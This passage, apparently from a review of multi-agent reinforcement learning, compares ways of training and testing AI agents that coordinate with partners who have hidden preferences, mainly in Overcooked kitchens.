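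The constant $c_k$ puts every event on the same scale, so that common events don't outweigh rare ones. Checking every possible set of 18 partners would take too long, so the program builds the set greedily. It picks the first partner at random and then repeatedly adds the partner that raises $ED(S)$ the most, which is the one with the largest total difference from those already chosen.

Here is an invented example with three partners and room for two.

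| Partner | Weight: onion in pot | Weight: tomato in pot | Weight: dish taken | Onions in pot | Tomatoes in pot | Dishes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| B | −10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 |

The largest counts are 4 onions, 20 tomatoes and 10 dishes, so the three constants are 1/4, 1/20 and 1/10. The normalised difference between A and B is

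$$\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{2}{20}+\tfrac{0}{10}=0.35,$$

and the difference between A and C is

$$\tfrac{3}{4}+\tfrac{20}{20}+\tfrac{8}{10}=2.55.$$

If the program starts with A, it adds C and drops B. If it starts with B or C, it keeps both of those and drops A. Either way, the pool ends up with one tomato cook and one dish collector. B's dislike of onions made its reward different from A's but hardly changed its behaviour, because a cook who is busy fetching tomatoes rarely touches an onion.

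The rule doesn't always remove duplicates, though. Suppose five partners differ in only one event, with counts of 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10. Once the program has chosen a 0 and a 10, the other three partners are tied, so it may choose the second 10. It will then choose the second 0, whose differences from the chosen partners add up to 20 before normalising, rather than the 5, whose differences add up to 15. The chosen set then consists of two pairs of duplicates and leaves out the moderate partner. This weakness comes from adding up the differences between pairs, and Yu and colleagues don't discuss it.

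### Training the adaptive agent

The 18 biased partners make up half of the pool. The other half consists of untrained, half-trained and fully trained copies from six runs of Maximum Entropy Population training, which rewards partners for the task's score and for varied actions. These partners prepare the agent for people who do want points. The agent trains for 100 million time steps to maximize the task's score, with partners drawn at random from all 36.

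Yu and colleagues chose a pool size of 36 because a larger pool did not help the older methods. When they doubled the pools for Fictitious Co-Play and Maximum Entropy Population training to 72, scores with human proxies changed by less than 7 points in each of the three onion kitchens. They did not report the same check for Hidden-Utility Self-Play, whose pool must represent more kinds of partners.

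Unlike the biased partners' networks, the adaptive agent's network has a memory. During training, a second network called the critic estimates how many points the agent can expect. Yu and colleagues include the partner's identity in the critic's input, which makes the estimates more accurate because the agent can expect fewer points in the same kitchen with a dish collector than with a good cook. The agent never receives this information and has to infer it from play.

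The method also needs large batches, meaning many games played in parallel before each update of the agent. Yu and colleagues used 300. With 50 or 100, training became very unstable and broke down in three of the five kitchens. They attribute this to the variety of the partners, because what works with one may fail with another, and the average over a small batch depends heavily on which partners it includes. With 36 partners, the chance that any given partner is missing from a batch is about 1 in 4 for 50 games and about 1 in 5,000 for 300.

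### Removing parts of the method

To test how they had built the pool, Yu and colleagues trained agents with two other pools and paired those agents with human proxies. These are the scores, averaged over the agent's two starting positions.

| Pool | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 filtered biased partners and 18 task-score partners (full method) | 259 | 160 | 107 |
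| 36 unfiltered biased partners and 18 task-score partners | 260 | 139 | 84 |
| 36 unfiltered biased partners only | 264 | 158 | 97 |

When duplicate partners were not filtered out, the agent's score fell by a little more than one soup per game in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Without the task-score partners, it fell by half a soup in Counter Circuit and hardly at all elsewhere. Yu and colleagues conclude that duplicates harm the agent's ability to generalise and that some task-score partners are worth including.

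The bottom two rows make this explanation doubtful. Neither pool was filtered, and the larger one differs only in adding 18 task-score partners. If those partners helped, agents trained with the larger pool should have scored higher, but they scored 19 points lower in Coordination Ring and 13 lower in Counter Circuit. Perhaps the larger pool left too few games with each partner, but doubling the older methods' pools had made little difference. The full method still scored best of the three in both kitchens, so it works there, though the reason is unclear.

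Yu and colleagues also did not repeat these ablations in Distant Tomato, so it is unknown how much filtering matters when the partner insists on tomatoes, even though the method is designed for people with such preferences.

### Who decides what people might prefer

Simulated preferences can represent only those that researchers think to include. Simmons and colleagues considered rewarding their Lunar Lander partners for taking risks, saving fuel or being cautious, but decided against it. They argue that such rewards encode "designer bias" and push partners into artificial niches instead of reproducing how people differ. They prefer limits on reaction time and perception because researchers can measure these, whereas hidden preferences can't be observed directly. Yu and colleagues partly acknowledge the problem, listing the need for domain knowledge to choose the events as a limitation of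 their method.

The designers' guesses affect the weights as well as the list of events. In Distant Tomato, the weight for taking an onion is −5, 0 or 5, but the weight for taking a tomato is 0, 10 or 20, so 78% of random draws reward taking a tomato more than taking an onion, and 11% do the reverse. Yu and colleagues may have chosen these values because the task-score partners in the other half of the pool cook onions. Still, they knew to prepare for partners who prefer tomatoes in that kitchen, and they chose weights that made this bias more likely.

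They also gave the adaptive agent extra rewards there during training:

- 10 points for fetching a tomato when a pot held only tomatoes, still had room, and the partner wasn't already carrying one;
- 5 points for adding a tomato where it kept the soup's full value;
- minus 15 points for putting a tomato in an empty pot.

The agent earned points for helping with a tomato soup and lost points for starting one. Such training bonuses faded to nothing by the end of training in the other kitchens, but only to half their original size in Distant Tomato. Yu and colleagues describe the bonuses as part of the training for all the methods they compare, so agents trained with other pools could apparently earn them too. However, those agents had few tomato soups to help with because their partners cooked onions. The biased pool was still necessary for learning to help, but the agent's good play in Distant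 Tomato did not result from random preferences alone.

However, a designer who draws weights at random doesn't have to know which preferences people have. Rewarding a few events can produce habits that aren't on the list. For example, if a cook in Counter Circuit earns 10 points for every onion it takes from the dispenser and nothing for putting it in a pot, it has to set each onion down before taking the next. It may well cover the counters with onions, although the table lists no event involving counters. The method also needs no recordings of people, which take time and money to collect and may raise privacy concerns.

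This reply is weaker for complicated preferences, because random draws of weights are less likely to include them. For example, a cook might gain points for tomatoes in the pot and lose them for onions. One draw in nine has that pair of weights, so the chance that all 36 draws miss it is about 1%. A preference that requires particular values for five events, each with three possible values, comes up in only one draw in 243, so the chance that the 36 draws include it is about 14%.

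Even unlimited draws would miss any preference that cannot be expressed in terms of the events, and would not show how common each preference is. Yu and colleagues suggest estimating the distribution of rewards from human data. This would help with the frequencies, but the method would lose the advantage of needing no human data.

Simmons and colleagues' alternative doesn't avoid the problem either, because their slowed partners did not pick up people's habit of favouring one side thruster. A designer who wants partners with preferences still needs a source for those preferences.

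### Choosing weights and partners more carefully

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, use event rewards to build partners for testing agents rather than training them. Their partners always receive the task's score as well:

$$R_w=R+\sum_k w_k\phi_k.$$

They also limit how large the weights can be and how many events can have one, to prevent sabotage and very unusual behaviour. This makes the partners more plausible as colleagues, but it leaves out people who don't care about the score at all.

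Their way of picking partners is a more important change. Two partners can behave differently and still need the same help. A cook who collects dishes and a cook who waits at the serving area both need somebody to fill the pots, so practising with both teaches an agent little more than practising with one. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the best responses to the partners instead of the partners themselves. They describe each best response by a list of event counts $\theta_i$ and look for a set with a large determinant of the matrix whose entries are $\theta_i\cdot\theta_j$. For two partners, this determinant is

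$$|\theta_1|^2|\theta_2|^2-(\theta_1\cdot\theta_2)^2.$$

The determinant is zero if the two lists are identical, and also for any larger set that contains such a pair. Selecting by the determinant would therefore exclude the twins that can pass Yu and colleagues' sum. The idea could be added to Hidden-Utility Self-Play with little extra work, since that method already trains a companion for every biased partner and the companion approximates the best response.

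In *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, Powell and colleagues vary the bonuses that partners receive for intermediate steps. The six bonuses are for putting an ingredient in a pot, taking a dish, picking up a soup, and standing near the dishes, a pot or a soup. Each bonus has a weight between 0 and 10, and the partner always earns the task's score too. The partners therefore differ in how they like to work, but none has a reason to spoil a soup.

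The researchers compare four ways of choosing ten sets of weights. The simplest is to draw them at random. The second, a stratified grid, divides the range of each weight into ten equal parts and uses every part once to spread out the values. For the third, the researchers trained a small neural network on 41 earlier results to predict the score, used it to rate 1,000 random sets and kept the best. For the fourth, they gave the same 41 results and the game's code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked it for ten sets that would produce varied and capable partners.

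For each set of weights, the researchers use Trajectory Diversity to train a group of partners, and they train one agent to play with all of them. The ten resulting agents then choose each move by vote, taking the most popular action. The table shows the average task score in three kitchens with new partners whose bonuses the researchers drew at random. The kitchens come from a version of Overcooked that rewards early deliveries and penalizes late ones.

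| Method | Random3 | Random0_Medium | Unident_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified grid, ten agents voting | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |
| Score-predicting network, ten agents voting | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |
| Language model, ten agents voting | 104.1 | 47.1 | 72.5 |
| Random weights, ten agents voting | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| Same weights every time, ten agents voting | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Hidden-Utility Self-Play, one agent | 26.8 | 14.8 | 24.9 |
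| Trajectory Diversity, one agent | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |

Hidden-Utility Self-Play did very poorly here, perhaps mostly because it didn't have several agents vote on each action. Adding voting alone raised Trajectory Diversity's score from 20.6 to 67.4 in Random3. Nobody tested a vote among ten agents trained with partners who have hidden preferences. The top four methods also had an advantage because the test partners differed from one another in the same kind of bonus that those methods had varied in training.

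The comparison among the top five rows is fairer. Varying the weights helped in all three kitchens, and the stratified grid beat plain random draws in each. Yu and colleagues could make the same change to their own search without extra training. But variety was not the only thing that mattered, since the score-predicting network's choices did about as well as the grid while covering just 63% of the possible range of weights, compared with the grid's 97%.

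Voting is a poor way to help someone with an unusual preference. If one of the ten agents has learned to bring tomatoes and the other nine bring onions, the tomato agent loses every vote, even when the partner has clearly shown that she wants tomatoes. Yu and colleagues' single agent has a memory, so it can at least change what it brings in response to what she has done.

### Language models that propose the preferences

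Claude chose numbers for six bonuses that people had already listed. Other researchers ask language models to come up with the preferences, so the designer may not have to write the list.

*LLM-Assisted Semantically Diverse Teammate Generation for Efficient Multi-agent Coordination* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents SemDiv, a method in which a language model describes a new way of playing in words and then writes a reward function for it. A partner trains on that reward, and the program checks that the partner's behaviour makes sense, differs from that of earlier partners and matches the description. The agents then learn to work with this partner, and the cycle repeats. The agents develop several specialised policies, and a language model picks the one that seems to suit a new teammate. This avoids the problem with voting, provided the model picks correctly.

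A reward function written by a person or a language model can fail to produce the intended behaviour. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) avoids rewards by having a language model write the partner's policy directly as a program. The model first generates many more behaviours than needed, such as a cook who specialises in carrying onions to the pot, and selects the best. It then turns each description into code, and a second model checks for mistakes and suggests corrections until the partner behaves as described or the attempts run out.

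They compared the two approaches using the same descriptions in Overcooked and three simpler games. A model that can read images judged whether the partner followed its description in each trial game. On average, the coded partners did so in 66% of games and the reward-trained partners in 43%. In Overcooked, the figures were 63% and 41%. Agents trained with the coded partners also scored higher with new partners in all four games. The same language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the code and judged the results, and the program kept revising the code to pass that model's checks, so the coded partners' advantage may be somewhat smaller than it looks.

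These results are also relevant to Hidden-Utility Self-Play, though a failure of this kind does less harm there. When Yu and colleagues draw a set of weights, they have no description to compare the partner with. They want a varied pool, and a partner who does something unexpected may still add variety. But a designer who wants a specific preference in the pool would do better to check the partner's behaviour than to trust its reward.

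Teiletche and colleagues also measured how many different behaviours a pool needs. They kept the pool at eight partners and changed how many were distinct. With one or two distinct behaviours, every agent scored about zero with at least one of the four scripted test partners in Overcooked. From three upwards, the score with the worst partner rose sharply, and the average score levelled off after four. Their kitchen has only a few jobs to share out, so a game with more ingredients would presumably need more distinct behaviours.

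The gain in Overcooked varied widely between training runs. Over five runs, the PopGen agents averaged 31 points with their worst test partner, but the standard deviation was 45, so some runs must have gone badly. The best competing method, from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, averaged 11 points with hardly any variation. The researchers did not compare PopGen with Hidden-Utility Self-Play, and they did not test the agents with people.

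A language model may generate preferences that a designer would miss, since it was trained on a great deal of writing by and about people. But it has no more access to the unknown population $P_H$ than the designer does. In PopGen, a language model rates each proposed behaviour, partly on whether a real player might plausibly play that way. The guess about human bias then comes from the model instead of the designer, and it is still not checked against how people actually play.

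*Algorithmic Prompt Generation for Diverse Human-like Teaming and Communication* (2025) begins with such a check. The researchers watched teams of people play a cooking game called Steakhouse and found that the teams differed in, for example, how they divided the work. They then searched automatically for prompts that make language-model players differ in the same ways. A designer still has to specify those ways, but can now base them on observed differences between people instead of imagined ones.

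## Tests with artificial partners whose biases are known

Designers who train an agent with a pool of partners whose preferences they guessed must still test whether it can help a partner from outside that pool. People are hard to use for this test because nobody knows exactly what they want, and they may change their minds during a game. An artificial partner keeps the bias it was given for as many games as the designers choose to run, so if the agent fails, they know which bias it couldn't handle.

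### Cooks that follow a script

Yu and colleagues wrote several scripts that each follow a simple routine. The placement scripts repeatedly carry either onions or tomatoes to the pots and never serve a soup. The placement-and-delivery scripts do this half the time and try to deliver soup the other half. The "everywhere" scripts cover the counters with onions or dishes. In Counter Circuit, another script puts onions only on the middle counter, where the agent can pick them up for the pot. When a script can't follow its routine, such as when every pot is full, it walks to a random empty square.

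The table compares the Hidden-Utility Self-Play agent with the best of three other agents, one each trained with Fictitious Co-Play, Maximum Entropy Population training and Trajectory Diversity. The scores are averages over both starting positions and five training runs.

| Kitchen | Script | Hidden-Utility Self-Play | Best other agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | Onion placement | 376.8 | 334.8 | +42.0 |
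| Asymmetric Advantages | Onion placement and delivery | 300.1 | 298.5 | +1.6 |
| Coordination Ring | Onions everywhere | 121.2 | 124.0 | −2.8 |
| Coordination Ring | Dishes everywhere | 115.4 | 107.3 | +8.1 |
| Counter Circuit | Onions everywhere | 107.5 | 88.9 | +18.6 |
| Counter Circuit | Dishes everywhere | 78.5 | 57.2 | +21.3 |
| Counter Circuit | Onions on the middle counter | 148.2 | 111.4 | +36.8 |
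| Distant Tomato | Tomato placement | 277.9 | 23.3 | +254.6 |
| Distant Tomato | Tomato placement and delivery | 234.6 | 180.4 | +54.2 |
| Many Orders | Tomato placement | 317.8 | 282.6 | +35.2 |
| Many Orders | Tomato placement and delivery | 324.5 | 329.1 | −4.6 |

With the tomato-placing script in Distant Tomato, the Hidden-Utility Self-Play agent delivered almost 14 soups per game, while the other agents delivered about one. In the other ten pairings, it scored an average of 21 points more than they did, or roughly one soup. In three of those, the difference was under 5 points, which Yu and colleagues treat as a tie.

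The twelvefold score in Distant Tomato depends on a partner that only fetches tomatoes. When the scripted partner spent half its time on deliveries, the advantage fell to 30%, mostly because the other agents did far better. They probably had more chances to finish an onion soup before a tomato went into it. Someone who wants tomato soup will usually want to serve it too, so the script that also delivers is more realistic, and 30% is a better guide to the agent's advantage with such a person.

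Results also depend on the kitchen. In Many Orders, an agent that adds an onion to two tomatoes does not spoil the soup, because a soup with those ingredients is on order. The other agents scored between 226 and 283 there when paired with the script that only places tomatoes.

### How new the scripts were to the agent

Yu and colleagues kept the scripts out of training and checked that they differed from the training partners. They paired every biased training partner and every script with the finished agent $\pi_A$ and counted the events in each game. For a partner $\pi$, they then measured the distance to its nearest neighbour among all the others:

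$$D(\pi)=\min_{\pi'\neq\pi}\sum_k c_k\,\big|EC_k(\pi,\pi_A)-EC_k(\pi',\pi_A)\big|.$$

Depending on the kitchen, the average distance was 0.55 to 0.70 for training partners and 0.72 to 1.90 for scripts. The scripts' average was highest in Distant Tomato. The scripts were therefore not copies of training partners.

But a script can be far from the training partners without needing a new kind of help. A script that puts 30 tomatoes in the pots is far from a training partner that puts in 15, yet the agent should do the same thing with both. Each of the 36 draws of a hidden reward function also had a two-in-nine chance of giving a partner points for putting tomatoes in the pot and none for onions. The chance that all 36 missed this combination is about 1 in 8,500. The agent had almost certainly practised with partners whose rewards favoured what the script does, unless the filter for near-duplicates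 removed them all.

The scripts that use the counters are a somewhat stricter test, because none of the hidden rewards involved counters. With these scripts, the advantage ranged from zero in Coordination Ring to nearly two soups in Counter Circuit. Even these habits were not entirely new, since a partner rewarded for taking onions from the dispenser has to put them down somewhere. None of the scripted partners had a preference unrelated to the rewarded events, such as always walking anticlockwise.

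### Slow partners in Lunar Lander

Simmons and colleagues tested whether practice with slow, imperceptive partners prepares an agent for other kinds of partner. They compared four ways of training the agent that fires the main engine: practice with their constrained partners, Fictitious Co-Play, population-based training with 45 frozen partners, and self-play. In self-play, the main-engine agent and one side-thruster partner took turns learning.

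Each method produced ten agents. Every agent then flew with 15 new partners from each of the four families. Each pair played twice from each of 20 fixed starting positions, for a total of 96,000 games. In the self-play family only, each agent also met the partner it had trained with. At the end of a game, a safe landing earns up to 100 points and a crash loses 100.

| Agent trained with | Score with partners made the same way | Score with the other three families | Change, with 95% interval |
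|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained partners | 203.4 | 266.6 | +63.1 (23.1 to 125.3) |
| Population-based training | 277.9 | 242.9 | −34.9 (−58.3 to −15.8) |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 280.1 | 232.6 | −47.6 (−70.7 to −28.9) |
| Self-play | 242.7 | 222.7 | −19.9 (−51.1 to 5.5) |

Only the agents trained with constrained partners did better with unfamiliar families. Constrained partners are the hardest to fly with, whoever operates the main engine, so these agents started from the lowest score and had the most room to improve. For this reason, Simmons and colleagues do not conclude that these are the best agents.

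The difficulty of playing with constrained partners also exaggerates the other agents' losses, because their unfamiliar partners include the constrained family. The published differences allow a correction. With constrained partners, the population-based agents scored about 193 and the Fictitious Co-Play agents about 183. Excluding those games shrinks the drop with unfamiliar partners from 35 points to 10 for population-based training and from 48 to about 22 for Fictitious Co-Play, while self-play shows a small rise. Much of the apparent dependence on familiar partners was therefore due to the difficulty of the constrained family.

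A fairer comparison uses only partners from families that neither agent trained with. With these partners, the agents trained with constrained partners scored 4.5 points less than the population-based agents and 4.0 points more than the Fictitious Co-Play agents, both within the margin of error. They beat the self-play agents by 27.5 points, with an interval from 8.7 to 52.7.

So practising with slow partners did not make the agents worse with quick ones. The benefit with slow partners was also fairly small, even though no other agents had practised with partners of that kind. The agents led Fictitious Co-Play by 20.8 points, with an interval that only just excludes zero (0.1 to 43.7), and their 10.5-point lead over population-based training could be chance. One possible reason the benefit was small is that a slow partner is still trying to land the craft. An agent that expects quicker reactions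 is badly prepared for such a partner, but the two share a goal, unlike an onion cook and a tomato cook.

### Generating test partners automatically

Hand-written scripts contain only the habits their writers thought of, and each game needs new ones. ZSC-Eval, a test kit from Wang and colleagues, instead produces test partners by reinforcement learning. It trains each candidate partner on the task's score plus a few weighted events, alongside a second agent that approximates the best response to that partner.

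The program chooses among the candidates by repeatedly drawing random sets and keeping the one with the largest determinant, which measures how much the companions' behaviour differs. Each set's chance of being drawn is proportional to its determinant. The program also adds an earlier copy of each chosen partner that scores about half as much with the same companion. In Overcooked, this produced 20 or 30 test partners per kitchen, and each agent played 50 games with each partner.

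Some partners limit the score more than others, so Wang and colleagues do not average raw points. They divide what the agent earns with a partner by what the companion earns with it:

$$\text{proximity}(\pi_A,\pi_w)=\frac{J(\pi_A,\pi_w)}{J(\widehat{BR}(\pi_w),\pi_w)}.$$

Here $\widehat{BR}(\pi_w)$ is the companion. Suppose that an agent earns 45 points with a dish collector, with whom the companion earns 60, and 240 with a good cook, with whom the companion earns 300. The ratios are 0.75 and 0.80, so the agent does nearly as well as it could with both, although from the raw scores alone it would seem to fail with the dish collector. Yu and colleagues give no such reference score, so an agent that earns 78.5 with a script that covers Counter Circuit in dishes may be close to the best possible score or far below it.

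The final figure is the average of the middle half of the ratios. This makes it more stable, but it can hide the failures that matter most with biased partners, such as failures with a few tomato cooks in the population. With 20 test partners, the calculation drops the five lowest ratios, so an agent that spoils every soup for five partners and reaches 0.8 with the rest gets the same final figure as one that reaches 0.8 with everybody.

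### What ZSC-Eval found

Wang and colleagues compared seven training methods in nine Overcooked kitchens. Methods that train an agent with a pool of partners prepared in advance did best in most kitchens. In Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, the methods hardly differed, and even self-play did well. The methods differed more in kitchens where the cooks share more space and equipment, and also when the researchers added recipes. A larger partner pool clearly helped only with the extra recipes, which fits other researchers' finding that pool size had a weak effect in kitchens with one soup.

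Wang and colleagues also split the test partners into two halves by their self-play scores. With the higher-scoring half, the agents reached a smaller share of the companion's score, and enlarging the pool helped less. The researchers suggest that the pools contain too few kinds of skilled partner. The measure may also contribute. With a weak partner, even the companion has to do most of the work alone, so an agent that largely ignores its partner can score nearly as well. With a skilled partner, more of the score depends on working together, so doing well with weak partners does not guarantee doing well with skilled ones.

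To check the test partners against people, Wang and colleagues ranked five methods by their scores with people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, and then by their scores with three kinds of artificial partner. One of the methods, COLE, changes its partner pool during training. In the table, 1 is the best rank.

| Test partners | Hidden-Utility Self-Play | Maximum Entropy Population | Fictitious Co-Play | COLE | Self-play | Agreement with people |
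|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coordination Ring** | | | | | | |
| People | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
| ZSC-Eval partners | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Human proxies | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 |
| **Counter Circuit** | | | | | | |
| People | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
| ZSC-Eval partners | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Human proxies | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
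| Self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

The last column is Spearman's rank correlation. If $d$ is the difference between a method's two ranks, then for five methods it is

$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{5\,(5^2-1)},$$

which is 1 for identical rankings and falls by 0.1 when two neighbours swap places. ZSC-Eval reproduced the human order exactly in Counter Circuit and did no better than human proxies in Coordination Ring. This is encouraging but thin evidence. Self-play came last in every list, so the comparison rests on the order of four methods in two kitchens. Both kitchens stock only onions, so the check says nothing about partners who prefer another ingredient.

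### Whether event-based tests favour agents trained on events

Wang and colleagues object to testing with self-play agents because such agents resemble the training partners used in Fictitious Co-Play. The same objection applies to ZSC-Eval, because its partners, like the training partners in Hidden-Utility Self-Play, learn from rewards that are weighted sums of events. This might give Hidden-Utility Self-Play an unfair advantage.

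In Counter Circuit, Hidden-Utility Self-Play ranked first with both the event-based partners and people, but third with human proxies and fourth with self-play agents. The event-based partners therefore matched its rank with people better than the other two did in this kitchen. In Coordination Ring, it ranked one place higher with the event-based partners than with people, but it also ranked one place higher with human proxies, which have nothing to do with event rewards.

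A test in Google Research Football, a simulated football game, supports the same conclusion. The agent and its teammates attack a goal guarded by a defender and a keeper. The test partners were again generated using event rewards, but Hidden-Utility Self-Play reached a proximity of 0.80, compared with 0.81 for Trajectory Diversity and 0.78 for both Fictitious Co-Play and Maximum Entropy Population training. The intervals for these four methods overlap almost completely. Self-play reached only 0.20.

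These results make a large unfair advantage unlikely. One reason may be that ZSC-Eval's partners are always rewarded for the task's score and have few weighted events, whereas half of the random draws in Hidden-Utility Self-Play give the score no weight. But a small advantage could easily go unnoticed with so few methods and such wide intervals. Researchers could look for one by splitting the list of events in two, training with partners rewarded for one half and testing with partners rewarded for the other. If the agent's lead disappeared, that would show it had learned to handle particular events rather than biased partners in general.

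Such a split would still leave out any preference that the listed events don't capture. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that designers have to choose the events by hand and can hardly list them all.

### Unusual preferences or unusual states

Part of the gain from hidden preferences could come from the variety of states that biased partners create, rather than from the preferences themselves. These partners leave dishes on counters, stand in odd places and put tomatoes in pots, so an agent that trains with them sees many states it would otherwise never see. Gessler and colleagues showed that varying the starting states alone removes much of the coordination failure between self-play agents in the original kitchens.

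This explanation fits especially well for the scripted partners that clutter the counters in Counter Circuit. Gessler and colleagues had observed trained agents getting stuck because of a few plates on the counters. An agent that has encountered crowded counters in training can work around them without knowing that its partner is biased toward dishes.

It may even explain part of the result with the tomato-placing script. The script starts many of the soups, so an agent that has learned to add only tomatoes to a pot that already holds one, and to serve whatever is ready, would deliver many tomato soups by reacting to the pot alone. Yu and colleagues' extra training rewards for helping with tomato soups encouraged this behavior.

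The two explanations imply different behavior when the pot is empty, because only an agent that remembers its partner's earlier soups has a reason to hold back its onion then. Total scores do not show how often the agent held back. Counting the onions it put in empty pots, early and late in its games with the tomato script, would help to distinguish the explanations.

A proper control needs three agents with the same network and the same amount of training. The first trains with partners that pursue the task's score. The second trains with those partners too, but its games start from states saved from the games of biased partners. The third trains with the biased partners themselves. If $J_0$, $J_S$ and $J_B$ are their scores with new biased partners, then

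$$J_B-J_0=(J_S-J_0)+(J_B-J_S).$$

The first bracket is the gain from seeing unusual states, and the second is the additional gain from the biased partners. If $J_S$ were close to $J_B$, designers would not need to invent preferences.

Saved states are not quite a fair substitute, because a partner that plays for points will soon clear the counters and return to onions, so the second agent would spend less of each game in unusual states than the third. Another control could keep the biased partners but swap them at random every few seconds. The kitchen would stay just as messy, but a partner's past behaviour would be little help in predicting what comes next. Any advantage of training with consistent partners would then come from learning to recognise their habits.

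None of these four groups ran either control. Yu and colleagues changed the partners but not the starting states. Gessler and colleagues changed the starting states, but none of their partners had a hidden preference. Wang and colleagues and Simmons and colleagues compared complete training methods, which differ in both their partners and their starting states.

The closest comparison comes from Gessler and colleagues, who built kitchens with a hidden recipe. They trained some agents there with varied starting states and others with a small Fictitious Co-Play pool. These are the average cross-play scores in pairs of kitchens that differ in size or shape.

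| How a cook can learn the recipe | Varied starting states | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|
| The partner presses a button that reveals it | −17 and −16 | 46 and 6 |
| The game signals whether a delivery was correct | −55 and −12 | 6 and 23 |
| The partner begins to cook it | 112 and 60 | 1 and 13 |

Varied partners gave the better score in the four kitchens with a button or a delivery signal, while varied states did better in the two where the partner's cooking shows the recipe. The advantage of varied partners is less impressive than it looks, because a wrong dish loses 20 points and an agent that serves nothing scores about zero. Only the score of 46 is clearly better than serving nothing, and it varied widely between pairs. Distant Tomato resembles the kitchens in the last row, since a tomato in the pot shows which soup the partner is making, so varied states are worth testing there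 before anyone credits the whole gain to hidden preferences.

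## Learning human biases from recorded play, and testing against the resulting models

Partners built with scripts or event rewards have only the biases that researchers thought of. Recordings of real games contain the players' own habits, so designers have less to guess when they train partners on recordings. The usual method is behaviour cloning, which Carroll and colleagues used to build the first human proxies for Overcooked.

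### Why a clone plays like an average person

Behaviour cloning trains a network to maximise $\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$, where $a_t$ is the action the recorded person took in state $s_t$. Training does not use the score, so the network copies mistakes as readily as good moves.

Most datasets mix the games of many people. Let $\pi_i$ be the policy of person $i$, and let $P(i\mid s)$ be the share of recorded visits to state $s$ that came from her. With plenty of data, the best prediction is

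$$\pi_{BC}(a\mid s)=\sum_i P(i\mid s)\,\pi_i(a\mid s).$$

In effect, the clone imitates a different person at every step. Suppose that one recorded cook in five always makes tomato soup and the rest always make onion soup. When the pot already holds a tomato, the clone adds another, because only tomato cooks reached that state in the recordings. But when the pot is empty, the clone starts a tomato soup about one time in five, whatever it cooked before. A fifth of the real cooks would make five tomato soups in a row, while the clone would do so about once in 3,125 attempts.

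An agent that trains with this clone gains little from remembering what its partner cooked, just as with a Boltzmann-rational partner. A clone with memory can in principle avoid this problem by learning that one tomato soup usually follows another, but Carroll and colleagues' proxies had no memory.

### Hidden preferences tested with cloned partners

Yu and colleagues paired their agents with these proxies in three kitchens. The table gives the average points per game over five training runs, for each of the agent's two starting positions. The last column gives the best previously published result.

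| Kitchen and position | Hidden-Utility Self-Play | Maximum Entropy Population | Fictitious Co-Play | Trajectory Diversity | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages, 1 | 300.3 | 291.7 | 282.8 | 289.3 | 141.1 |
| Asymmetric Advantages, 2 | 217.1 | 203.4 | 203.8 | 194.2 | 84.6 |
| Coordination Ring, 1 | 160.0 | 161.8 | 161.3 | 150.8 | 92.7 |
| Coordination Ring, 2 | 160.6 | 164.2 | 161.0 | 142.1 | 107.3 |
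| Counter Circuit, 1 | 107.4 | 108.8 | 95.9 | 60.1 | 54.5 |
| Counter Circuit, 2 | 106.6 | 111.1 | 92.7 | 53.7 | 55.8 |

Hidden-Utility Self-Play led by 9 and 13 points in Asymmetric Advantages, each less than the value of one soup. In the other two kitchens, it was level with Maximum Entropy Population training, which assumes no bias.

Even the lead in Asymmetric Advantages is fragile. When Yu and colleagues doubled the pool for Maximum Entropy Population training, it scored 298.2 in the first position. When they made it practise more often with its hardest partners, it scored 218.8 in the second. Neither change closed the gap in both positions, but ordinary tuning moves the scores about as much as hidden preferences do. Yu and colleagues' own version of the method, which gave the adaptive agent a memory and a larger pool, among other changes, also beat the best earlier results by more than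 50 points in every row. With these partners, careful training mattered far more than assuming that people are biased.

Yu and colleagues argue that the proxies are too uniform to show the benefit. They point to the measurements described earlier, in which the proxies' share of the cooking and delivering covered only part of the range seen in humans.

This explains why the scores would be close, but it is not evidence that hidden preferences help with the people the proxies leave out. Those people may still play for points but divide the work differently, and the older pools could prepare an agent for that.

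### GAMMA gives each simulated partner a style

A designer can keep a clone from switching between people at every step by fixing which person it imitates for each game. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called GAMMA, which represents a partner's style as a latent variable $z$, a list of 16 numbers that nobody labels in advance. The numbers may come to reflect skill, speed, a preferred route or a mixture of these.

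GAMMA learns the styles with a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder reads a recorded game $\tau$ and gives a probability distribution $q(z\mid\tau)$ over the styles that could have produced it. The decoder takes a style and the game so far, and predicts the player's next action. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid\tau)}\Big[\sum_t\log p(a_t\mid z,\tau_{<t})\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)\Big],$$

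where $\tau_{<t}$ is the game before the player's next action. (The paper prints a plus sign before $\beta$, apparently by mistake, since it calls $\beta$ a penalty.)

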